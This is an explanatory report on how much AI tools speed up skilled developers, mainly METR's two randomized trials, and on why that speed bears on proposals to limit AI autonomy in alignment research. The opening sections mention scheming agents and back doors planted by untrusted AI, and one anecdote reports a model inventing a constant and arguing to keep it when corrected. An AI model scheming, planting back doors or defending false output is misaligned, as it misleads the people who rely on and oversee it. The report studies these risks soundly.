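# How much AI assistance speeds up researchers and software developers who stay in control

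## What a speedup measures, and why it bears on limits to AI autonomy

Software developers and researchers use AI tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write code, answer technical questions, summarise papers and draft text. Since 2023, economists, software companies, AI developers and independent testers have tried to measure how much faster skilled people work with these tools. Their results range from a slowdown to self-reported speedups of several times, partly because the tools changed so quickly and the studies measured different things. In 2023 the typical tool was an assistant that made suggestions or wrote drafts while a person decided each step. Coding agents, by contrast, plan and carry out many steps, such as editing files and running programs, without a person deciding each one. By May 2026 they could finish some software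 projects of days to weeks on their own, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

The size of the speedup matters for AI safety because some proposals involve deliberately giving up part of it. Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend. AI could do a good deal of that research itself, but a system with hidden aims is a poor choice for detecting hidden aims. Some researchers would therefore let AI help only by answering questions or drafting work for people to approve. These limits would slow the research, and in practice it matters by how much.

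In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known proposal of this kind, a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but would have no goals to pursue in the world. It would propose experiments to help decide between rival theories, and people would run them. They warn that an untrusted agent in the same role might write code with undetectable back doors. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, announced a formal safety case for the design in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). It says that the case rests on assumptions and does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, which LawZero is also working on. Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that the same mathematics could give an agent similar guarantees, so even this proposal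 may eventually go beyond answering questions.

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, call for AI that works with human researchers at every stage in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They expect this to be both faster and safer than full automation. They argue that people and AI are currently good at different things, and that AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself unaided. This is a position paper, and they did not measure speed.

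The opposite plan is to hand over more and more of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a version in which each generation of agents works with people to make the next generation safe, and people delegate a larger share each time. The plan depends on the first agent not scheming, that is, not secretly working toward its own aims. The argument for accepting that risk is mostly about time. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, perhaps very quickly, and human researchers are slow and scarce. That argument is much weaker if limits on AI slow the work only a little. If they slow it a lot, a developer who adopts them may fall behind developers who don't.

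### Four degrees of human control

The labels "assistant" and "agent" don't specify how much control a person keeps, since the same agent can run with a person approving every command or with nobody watching. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

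Four arrangements cover most of what matters for speed. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot answers medical questions less accurately when they contain spelling mistakes.

- AI only answers questions. The researcher asks how to generate realistic misspellings and which statistical test to use. She writes the program, runs it and writes up the result herself.
- A person approves each action. The AI proposes to create a file, then to edit it, then to send a thousand questions to the chatbot. Nothing happens until she agrees to that step.
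- A person reviews finished work. She describes the experiment and goes to a meeting. When she comes back there is a program, a table of results and a draft write-up, and she checks them before anyone relies on them.
- AI works without review. The AI runs the experiment, accepts its own result and uses it to choose the next experiment.

The researcher's time goes to different things at each level of AI autonomy. When the AI only answers questions, she still does the programming and debugging. When she approves its actions, the AI does most of that work, but she has to stay at the screen. If she reviews only finished work, she is free until the end, though the review can take a long time when she has to reconstruct what the AI did and why. With no review, she spends no time checking, and mistakes carry over into the next experiment.

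Other scales divide the range more finely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The name "approver" can mislead, because at that level the agent asks for permission only in specified risky situations, which is much looser than asking before each action. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts systems by who validates each improvement. In nearly all the work it covers, an automatic test supplies the feedback and people audit the outcomes, which is close to a person reviewing finished work.

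Comparing a 2023 chatbot with a 2026 agent can't show how much human control alone reduces the speedup, because the two differ in both model quality and the degree of control. An experiment to measure that would have to hold the model fixed and vary the degree of control.

### From a change in time to a speed factor

Some studies report a change in time and others a change in output, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The speed factor puts both on the same scale. It is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so a value above 1 is a speedup and one below 1 is a slowdown.

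METR's first trial with developers found in early 2025 that tasks took 19% longer with AI, which is a speed factor of 1/1.19 = 0.84. If a task takes 18% less time, the factor is 1/0.82 = 1.22. The percentage of time saved and the percentage gain in speed differ more as the savings grow. Cutting the time by half doubles the speed, and cutting it by 80% multiplies the speed by five.

Speed factors for separate tasks can't simply be averaged. Suppose AI doubles a person's speed on tasks that fill half the working day and does nothing for the other half. The day's work then takes three quarters of the time, so the overall factor is 1/0.75, or about 1.33, whereas a plain average would give 1.5. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the general rule for a fixed mix of tasks as 1 / ((1 − s) + s/β), where s is the share of time the sped-up tasks took before AI and β is the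 speed factor on them. A fivefold speedup on a tenth of the day gives an overall factor of 1/0.92, or about 1.09, because the other nine tenths take as long as before.

### Three measures of the gain

People don't keep a fixed mix of tasks, though. When AI makes some work cheap they do more of it, and then "how much faster are you with AI?" has more than one correct answer. In a note of May 2026 METR separated three measures of what it calls "uplift":

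- The gain on old tasks is the speed factor on the mix of tasks people did before AI was available (an average workday in 2021, say).
- The gain on new tasks is the speed factor on the mix they choose once AI is available, including tasks for which they don't use it.
- The gain in value is the factor by which the worth of their output rises, after they have rearranged their time.

METR argues that, under some simplifying assumptions, the three come in a fixed order:

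gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

Its example is a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that others review before it joins the main code.) Without AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, so the output becomes four documents and eight pull requests.

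With AI, the old day's work takes 4 + 2 = 6 hours, so the gain on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. Without AI, the new day's work would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours, so the gain on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. The gain in value depends on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. As an illustration, METR sets value equal to the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which rises from 4 to about 5.66, a gain of 41%.

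The order follows from the options the engineer turned down. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and done a third more of everything. The mix they chose must be worth at least as much, so the gain in value is at least 33%. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new mix in eight hours, but preferred four documents and four pull requests. The old mix was therefore worth at least two thirds of the new one, so the new mix is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old. Economists have known this result since Konüs's 1924 work on the cost of living, which used prices where this example uses hours.

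The more AI changes how long some tasks take relative to others, the wider the gap between the bounds. In METR's extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 of a pull request |
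| Eight hours with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Gain on old tasks | 8/6 = 1.33 (+33%) | 8/4.8 = 1.67 (+67%) |
| Gain in value | 1.41 (+41%) | 2.24 (+124%) |
| Gain on new tasks | 12/8 = 1.50 (+50%) | 24/8 = 3.00 (+200%) |

So one engineer, with one tool, could truthfully report working 1.67 times or 3 times as fast. The gain in value depends on how readily the sped-up tasks can replace the rest. Cunningham calculates the gain from a fivefold speedup on tasks that used to take a tenth of a person's working time. If the tasks are only useful in fixed proportions, output rises by 8.7%. It rises by 17.5% if people keep dividing their time as before, and by 40% if they can shift fairly easily toward the sped-up work. If the sped-up task could replace everything else, output would rise by 400%, because the person would do only that task.

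### When the order holds, and tasks worth little

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) states the conditions. A person divides a fixed amount of time between tasks to get the most value. Value scales in proportion, so doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. METR adds that the person must have accurate beliefs about how much AI helps with each task.

These assumptions may not hold in research. A second experiment on a question is often worth less than the first, so value doesn't rise in proportion to the number of experiments. People's beliefs about AI can be badly wrong. People also spend time on a tool today to get better at it next year, and there is no agreed way to divide a week of research into tasks. METR accepts that such problems can reverse the order of the gains. Suppose the engineer from the simple example wrongly thinks AI helps with documents, and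 spends his eight hours writing six documents and four pull requests. The same work would take ten hours without AI, so the gain on new tasks is only 25%, below the 33% on old tasks. Under the same value formula, the gain in value is lower still, at about 22%.

The opposite problem, in which the speedup on new tasks far exceeds the gain in value, is probably more common with current agents. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for low-value tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. The name comes from Cunningham's draft, where he compares AI less to a discount on every car than to a Cadillac at the price of a Toyota. Cunningham also imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. If those reviews count as eight hours of work, he does about 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But he would never have spent a whole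 day on them without AI, and he thinks his real gain is much lower than a doubling.

Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps once Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but they judge the change in value to be modest because he had built essentially no such software before. His earlier choice does show that an app was worth less to him than months of his time, but it doesn't show how much less. If an app is worth a week of his time and now takes ten minutes, the gain is still large. The same might be true of a safety experiment that was impractical before.

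The same reasoning applies to limits on AI if we compare agents that researchers use freely with AI that only answers questions, instead of comparing AI with no AI. Under the same assumptions, the slowdown on the tasks researchers choose when they have agents is an upper bound on the value they would lose under the limit, and the slowdown on the tasks they would choose under the limit is a lower bound. A study of the first set of tasks will therefore tend to overstate the loss, especially if many of them are Cadillac tasks.

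### What trials, records and surveys can show

In a randomized trial, chance decides which tasks or people get AI, so a difference in time is hard to attribute to anything else. The weakness is the choice of tasks. METR (2026) says the developers in its two 2025 trials plausibly chose a mix of tasks somewhere between the mix they did before AI and the mix they do with it, in which case the results don't exactly measure the speedup on either mix. Trials are also expensive, and may become more so as more tasks become a burden to do without AI.

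Company records and chat logs cover far more people and kinds of work at little cost, but they suffer from selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in the data differ from those left out. Tamkin and McCrory's 2025 estimate for the Claude chatbot is an example. As METR retraces it, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%, which gives a productivity gain of roughly 17%. METR thinks this gain is more likely too high than too low, even though the 11% comes from a list of old tasks, which could make the estimate too low. The 80% cut, a fivefold speedup, applies to the requests that people brought to Claude, and people bring the requests it helps with most.

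Surveys are cheap, and AI companies can easily run them among their own staff. Companies can also use them to ask directly about value, which stopwatches and logs can't measure directly. But the answer depends on which mix of tasks a respondent has in mind. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week making small websites that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That academic can accurately report a speed factor of 3.9, whatever the websites are worth. People also misjudge how long their work takes. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by about 40 percentage points on average.

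## METR's early-2025 trial: experienced developers took longer with AI

In early 2025 METR paid 16 programmers to work on their own open-source projects, let them use AI on about half of their tasks, and compared how long the tasks took. The wider question was whether AI tools were starting to speed up AI research itself, which METR (2025) described as a top priority to track. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, July 2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, and after the trial they believed it had saved them a fifth.

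Earlier experiments had mostly found speedups, but they used artificial exercises or counted output such as lines of code. AI can raise these counts without anyone getting more done, for example when code is longer but does the same thing, or when a developer splits one change into three. METR had developers define their tasks before they knew whether AI would be available, then measured how long the tasks took.

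### How the trial worked

METR found participants through its own contacts, online forums and emails to active contributors to popular projects. Fifty-one people filled in a first survey, and the results cover 16 of them. On average, these 16 developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to it. The projects included scikit-learn, a well-known machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code.

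Each developer listed real work they wanted to do on the project, such as fixing bugs or adding features. METR asked them to break up anything they expected to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. In the later part of the trial, they also rated how familiar they were with each kind of work.

METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on the task. (METR randomized 25 early tasks differently, and excluding them changes the slowdown from 19% to 20%.) The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden, and the average task took two hours.

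On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. On the rest, they could not use generative AI, including AI autocomplete, but could still search the web. METR gave most of them a subscription to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and coding agent. It also gave them a short live training session. The models they used most were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were at or near the frontier in February and March 2025, when the developers did most of the work.

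The developers then worked through their tasks in any order they liked and generally recorded their screens. They submitted each finished task to the project as a pull request, usually for another contributor to review, and made the changes the reviewer asked for. They reported the time they actively spent before and after the review, not counting time spent waiting for a reviewer. They earned $150 an hour in both conditions.

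### From the timings to the 19%

The quantity METR wanted is the percentage change in time:

S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

A value of −0.5 would mean that tasks take half as long with AI. The result was S = 0.19, a speed factor of 0.84.

A plain comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%. But chance had given the AI condition slightly harder work. The developers' own forecasts of the time needed without AI averaged 116 minutes for tasks that ended up in the AI condition and 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

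log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time the task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The regression compares tasks that developers had expected to be equally long, and β captures how much longer the ones where AI was allowed took. Taking logarithms makes the effect proportional, so a 20-minute task that takes 24 minutes counts the same as a 100-minute task that takes two hours. The percentage change is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives 19%. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the flip can't have influenced the forecasts, and including them in the regression removes a lot of noise.

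METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the change in completion time with AI, which means working at 0.98 to 0.72 times the speed without it. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with anything from almost no effect to a large slowdown.

Before the results were known, 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts also predicted them. They were given a description of the design, a list of the projects, and figures on how many of the developers had used AI tools before. METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate prediction. Both groups' predictions were further off than the developers' own. The speed factors below are converted directly from the percentages.

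| | Change in task time | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% shorter | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% longer | 0.84 |

### Where the time went

The screen recordings give some idea of what happened. METR had people label 143 hours of them, 29% of the developers' total working time, noting about every ten seconds what the developer was doing. Becker and colleagues dropped recordings that were broken, showed rule-breaking, or didn't match the reported time in length, and analysed the remaining 84 hours.

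With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 4% of their time waiting for output and about 9% reviewing and cleaning it up. They also spent time writing prompts, and were idle a little more.

That last figure allows a rough estimate of how much human control slowed the developers down. If they had skipped all of that checking and nothing had gone wrong as a result, tasks would still have taken about 1.19 × 0.91 = 1.08 times as long as without AI. The labellers started with the shorter recordings, which may not be typical, but the estimate suggests that checking was not the main problem with these tools. The developers also spent time on writing prompts and on attempts they later threw away.

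### Five causes with some support

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed evidence or none for the remaining ten. They warn that the data are too limited for firm conclusions about any single explanation.

One factor is that the AI's output often wasn't good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. They still spent time requesting, reading and often testing the ones they rejected, and one developer lost at least an hour on a task this way before he undid everything and wrote the code himself. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. All of them said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

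One participant was the only active maintainer of jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript with over a million lines of code. He did 19 tasks for the trial on weekends, nine of them with AI. Some of these involved writing many similar tests. Cursor's agent had plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, but its tests didn't follow the project's conventions, such as linking to the bug report that a test covers. After refining his prompt, he could get three or four good tests in a row before the output went wrong in some bizarre way and he had to restart the session. On another task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro added a constant that doesn't exist in the web standard he was implementing, and when he objected, it responded with arguments for keeping it.

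The AI's lack of background knowledge probably made this worse. After years on a project, people know a great deal that nobody has written down, such as which odd-looking line is there to keep old data working. The model lacks that knowledge, and the developer may not think to supply it. One participant compared the AI to a new contributor, who tends to make edits in the wrong place. The gap reflects the developers' expertise as well as the AI's weakness, since a person new to the code would have lacked the same knowledge.

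The size of the projects also seems to have contributed to the slowdown. Developers described agents that made unrelated edits elsewhere in the code or failed to apply changes to a very long file. These accounts are the only evidence, since all but a few of the projects were large and the trial had few smaller ones to compare them with.

There is better evidence that AI helped less when developers already knew how to do the task. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves as experienced, and on tasks they could do without looking things up. AI did sometimes save time on unfamiliar work. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes) for the first time, thought AI saved him three hours. It makes sense that experts gain least, since they can often write a small change about as fast as they can describe it.

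The fifth explanation is that the developers were too optimistic about AI, which would also explain why they kept using it, as the earlier explanations do not. They were free to ignore AI on any task, so if they had always noticed when it was slowing them down, they would have stopped using it and the loss should have been close to zero. They used AI in about 84% of the labelled recordings of tasks where it was allowed.

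### The gap between felt and measured speed

A developer who does a task with AI doesn't also do it without, so he has to guess how long it would have taken. Other things about the work can easily influence that guess. The maintainer of jsdom found repetitive tasks more engaging with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a game, but he doesn't think it was faster. Another developer said working with AI took less effort. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. They may have valued how easy it made the work, regardless of its effect on their speed.

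The developers expected AI to save them time overall, but it slowed them down. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take still correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). They also had some sense of where AI would help. They weren't slowed down on the tasks where they expected the largest time savings (a third or more), and the slowdown grew as their expected saving shrank.

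The evidence for the gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured effect is also statistically stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The confidence interval implies that the measured effect is a little over two standard errors from zero and about five from the 20% saving that the developers believed in. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.) The second figure is too high because it treats their average belief as exact. Still, even if the measured slowdown was due to chance and the true effect was zero, these developers overestimated AI by a wide margin.

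### How well the result holds up

The trial had only 16 developers, but it randomly assigned tasks rather than people, so each developer worked both with and without AI, and the comparison rests on 246 tasks. Times for individual tasks were very noisy. The maintainer of jsdom spent more than four hours with AI on a performance problem he had expected to take 30 minutes, and six minutes without AI on a bug he had expected to take 20. Much of this noise averages out over 246 tasks. Becker and colleagues found a similar effect when they calculated it in other ways, but the interval was somewhat wider when they allowed for chance in which developers took part as well as in which tasks they did. Because the lower end of the original interval was only +2%, this leaves a small speedup possible. About a quarter of the developers seem to have been faster with AI, though the estimates for individual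 developers are very uncertain.

The developers' self-reported times closely match the recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' own reports. Hourly pay is unlikely to explain the slowdown, since it gave developers no more reason to drag out a task with AI than without it. A few developers failed to finish some tasks, but among those who finished everything the slowdown was still 21%.

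The most discussed objection was that the developers lacked practice with the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, suggested that AI tools are much harder to learn than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who were still learning. He pointed to the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who had been faster with AI.

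Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied that some earlier experiments found speedups among people with no more practice, so inexperience alone can't explain why METR's result was different. The outside reviewers hadn't worried about Cursor beforehand, because people who know the common editor VS Code usually pick it up easily. The experts also knew how little experience the developers had and still predicted large time savings. Rush added that people who have relied on AI for years may get worse at working without it, which would make the measured speedup larger even if AI helped them no more than before.

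The data mostly support Rush. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks from each developer made little difference, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of Cursor use. Only one participant was originally counted as having more than 50 hours of experience, but a second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. He had been slower with AI, and grouping him with the other experienced user reduces their speedup from roughly 25% to about zero.

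Rush accepted that people may pick up some skills only after hundreds of hours, which the trial couldn't detect. He also doubted that any single cause explains the result. Willison agreed that looking for one was a shallow way to read the study, but he still picked one, which was how well the developers already knew their code.

The choice of projects limits where the result applies. All the developers worked on established code, and most worked on very large projects, often with strict standards for style, tests and documentation. In a new project, it matters less if the AI names things its own way. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups in small new projects or in code that the developer doesn't know. They also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents working without a human could often get the core of a task right in some of the same projects,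 but left out necessary tests or documentation. A project with looser standards might have accepted that work without changes.

It is harder to say how the two-hour limit affected the result. One participant described the tasks as his normal work, but "sampled from the small end". Small, well-defined tasks are easier for AI, which should have made it more useful, but experts also finish them quickly on their own, which leaves less time to save. The trial left out design discussions and reviewing other people's code, so it doesn't measure AI's effect on a whole working week.

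The choice of tasks, the usual weakness of such trials, is a more serious problem. One participant, who works on the website LessWrong, left important or daunting tasks off his list because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended new projects, where he thought AI might have helped more. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the work where AI was most useful. This problem was far more severe when METR repeated the trial in late 2025.

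Finally, developers may have done more work on the tasks where they could use AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the forecast size of the task, though the difference could be due to chance. If some of that code was extra testing or a more thorough fix, part of the added time went into better work. But the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against bigger tasks explaining the slowdown.

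### How much control the developers kept

Most of the work with AI fell between answering questions and producing finished work for review. Developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where they could use AI and its chat on 48%, using both on some. The agent could make several edits and run commands without asking at each step. The developer then reviewed the changes and accepted or rejected them. In the previous section's scheme, this is a person reviewing finished work, but the pieces were small. A larger piece might take the AI a couple of minutes, and one developer said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. A second person usually reviewed the result before it joined the project.

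The developers kept close control and were slower than without AI. The trial doesn't show whether the control slowed them down, because METR compared AI with no AI and did not compare different degrees of control. With models this unreliable, less checking would have let more bad code through. The trial also provides little evidence about running several agents at once, where a person reviews one agent's work while the others continue. The maintainer of jsdom, who worked on one task at a time, thinks parallel agents are the more promising way to save time on work like his.

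The trial's 19% slowdown is out of date as an estimate of how current agents affect developers' speed. The tools date from the first half of 2025, and some participants noticed large improvements in the models within months of their sessions. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025.

The evidence about self-assessment has aged better, because it concerns people more than models. The developers were experts on their own code and had used the tools for many hours, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A survey in which developers report a 20% gain is therefore weak evidence of any gain. Larger claims are harder to interpret. Developers in this trial believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but the measured factor was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If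 someone who reports working twice as fast makes the same error, the true factor is about 1.3. But nobody has shown that the error stays the same when the tools or the users change, and it might well be smaller when an agent finishes in minutes a job that used to take a week.

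## METR's late-2025 trial: signs of a speedup, and developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with more developers and newer tools, to see how the effect of AI had changed since its first. This time tasks took less time with AI on average, but by February 2026 METR no longer trusted the measurement. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers did not want to work without AI, so some declined to join and others withheld the tasks they least wanted to do by hand.

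The basic design was the same as before. METR (2026) had data from 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones, on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). The median developer had ten years of experience. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

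The tools had changed as well. Over the course of 2025, more open-source developers took up agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

### A speedup within the range of chance

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed factor (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
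| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both new intervals are consistent with no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts presenting the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal.

The evidence that the effect changed between the trials is somewhat better. If the intervals are 95% intervals and the two estimates are independent, the returning developers' result is a little over two standard errors from the first trial's. But only ten of the 16 original developers agreed to return, so the two results cover different groups, and the pay and tasks also differed.

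The gap between returning and new developers is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A real gap would be puzzling, because the new recruits included people working on small, young projects, where AI should have helped more.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

A growing share of developers told METR they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks they chose. One participant in the first trial wanted to help again but hesitated to return because he liked using AI. METR concludes that the trial is missing the developers who expect the most from AI, which probably makes the measured speedup too small.

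That conclusion holds only if the people who expect the most from AI are the ones it helps most. Developers in the first trial misjudged the average effect but had some sense of which tasks AI would help with, so the argument is more reliable for tasks missing from the trial than for people missing from it.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared going back to working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If he was right, the trial missed tasks that AI would have made 10 times as fast.

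This can hide a lot. Suppose a developer has eight small fixes that take two hours each with or without AI, and two large repetitive jobs that take ten hours each by hand but one hour each with AI.

| Invented tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small fixes | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Two large jobs | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| All ten tasks | 36 | 18 | 2 |

Suppose AI doubles a developer's speed across her whole task list. She doesn't want to risk 20 hours of drudgery without AI, so she submits only the small fixes, and the trial shows no effect.

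The bias is smaller if only some developers hold back their large tasks. Suppose every developer has the same ten tasks and four in ten developers hold back the large ones. The kind of regression METR used in the first trial would then show tasks taking about 26% less time with AI, compared with 37% if everyone submitted everything. (Even 37% is a speed factor of only 1.58, because the regression weights a two-hour task the same as a ten-hour one.) METR similarly says that selection seems to have affected a minority of its developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that this minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI.

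The lower pay probably made both kinds of selection worse. A developer who would do a ten-hour job by hand for $1,500 might refuse to do it for $500. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the selection, but because pay also fell, the rise in refusals isn't a reliable measure of how much the tools had improved.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of his no-AI tasks. If developers mainly gave up on tasks that were slow by hand, the no-AI tasks they did finish were unusually quick, which would also make the speedup look smaller than it was. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

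### Tasks that are hard to time or compare

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task, works on something unrelated for 40 minutes, and then spends ten minutes checking the result. Reporting 50 minutes would make AI look slower than it was, while reporting ten would leave out any time he lost by switching between the two jobs and might make AI look too fast. Some developers told METR that they found it hard to report time spent this way, and it isn't clear whether the resulting error makes AI look faster or slower.

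Differences in quality could also bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers said their finished work differed depending on whether they used AI, for example in the quality of the code or the amount of tests and documentation. The time saved would understate AI's benefit if developers used it to write extra tests, and overstate it if the code written with AI was careless.

Some developers also said that having agents led them to choose different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI, so the time saved may overstate the gain in value.

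METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the true speedup, and thinks AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February makes the stronger claim that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The timings alone don't support wording that strong. METR's view also draws on conversations with participants, whose accounts the first trial gives reason to distrust.

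Turning down paid work is more persuasive than a survey answer because it costs the developer money. But developers may refuse because they find working without AI unpleasant, whether or not AI makes them faster.

### How much the effect varied

METR published its data, and a pseudonymous blogger, TFD, searched them for tasks and developers with larger gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample, a speed factor of 1.06.

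TFD then separated the tasks on which developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour. Those took 12% less time with AI (a speedup factor of 1.14), and the rest took 5% less (1.05). In a second model, which let the effect vary by developer, the largest estimated gain was 25% less time (1.33).

Tasks with high expected savings do seem to have benefited more, which fits METR's explanation, but the evidence is weak. TFD gives no measure of uncertainty, so the gap between 12% and 5% may be due to chance. Its one-hour threshold was chosen after some experimentation, with the aim of leaning toward larger speedups. The threshold also favours long tasks, because saving an hour on a ten-hour job counts as large but cutting a 50-minute job to five minutes does not. Finally, the highest of several dozen noisy estimates is probably high partly by luck.

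TFD also tried a rough correction for selection, which assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing ones resemble those AI helped most in the data. This gives a time saving of about 20%, or a speed factor of 1.25. TFD's choices favour a high figure, and it says that the result is not a best guess. The correction could still be too small, because it uses only the range of effects seen inside the trial. It can't account for a job that drops from 20 hours to two if nobody submitted a job like that. Very large gains therefore remain possible, but they would have to come mostly from work that the trial didn't observe.

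### What METR proposed instead

METR listed six ways to continue:

- shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules
- observational data, from public coding statistics to transcripts of people's sessions with agents
- questionnaires with more careful questions, along with studies of how people use their time
- experiments in which everyone gets a fixed task, with or without AI
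- evaluations of what agents can do on their own
- trials that randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing

The last design removes developers' reason to hold back particular tasks. But someone who won't do half their work without AI is even less likely to risk having to do all of it without AI, and METR expects such a trial to be worse at detecting an effect. Bowley doubts that any controlled experiment is practical now that everyone uses these tools.

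A week before the update, METR (2026) published results from one of the cheaper approaches, an exploratory analysis of 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session. METR compared this estimate with the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. Speed factors for individual people ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

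These factors are a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. They leave out work done without Claude Code and include tasks that people would never have done by hand. In a check of eight pull requests by one staff member, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The language model's estimates also tended to be longer than people's and were typically off by a factor of two to three.

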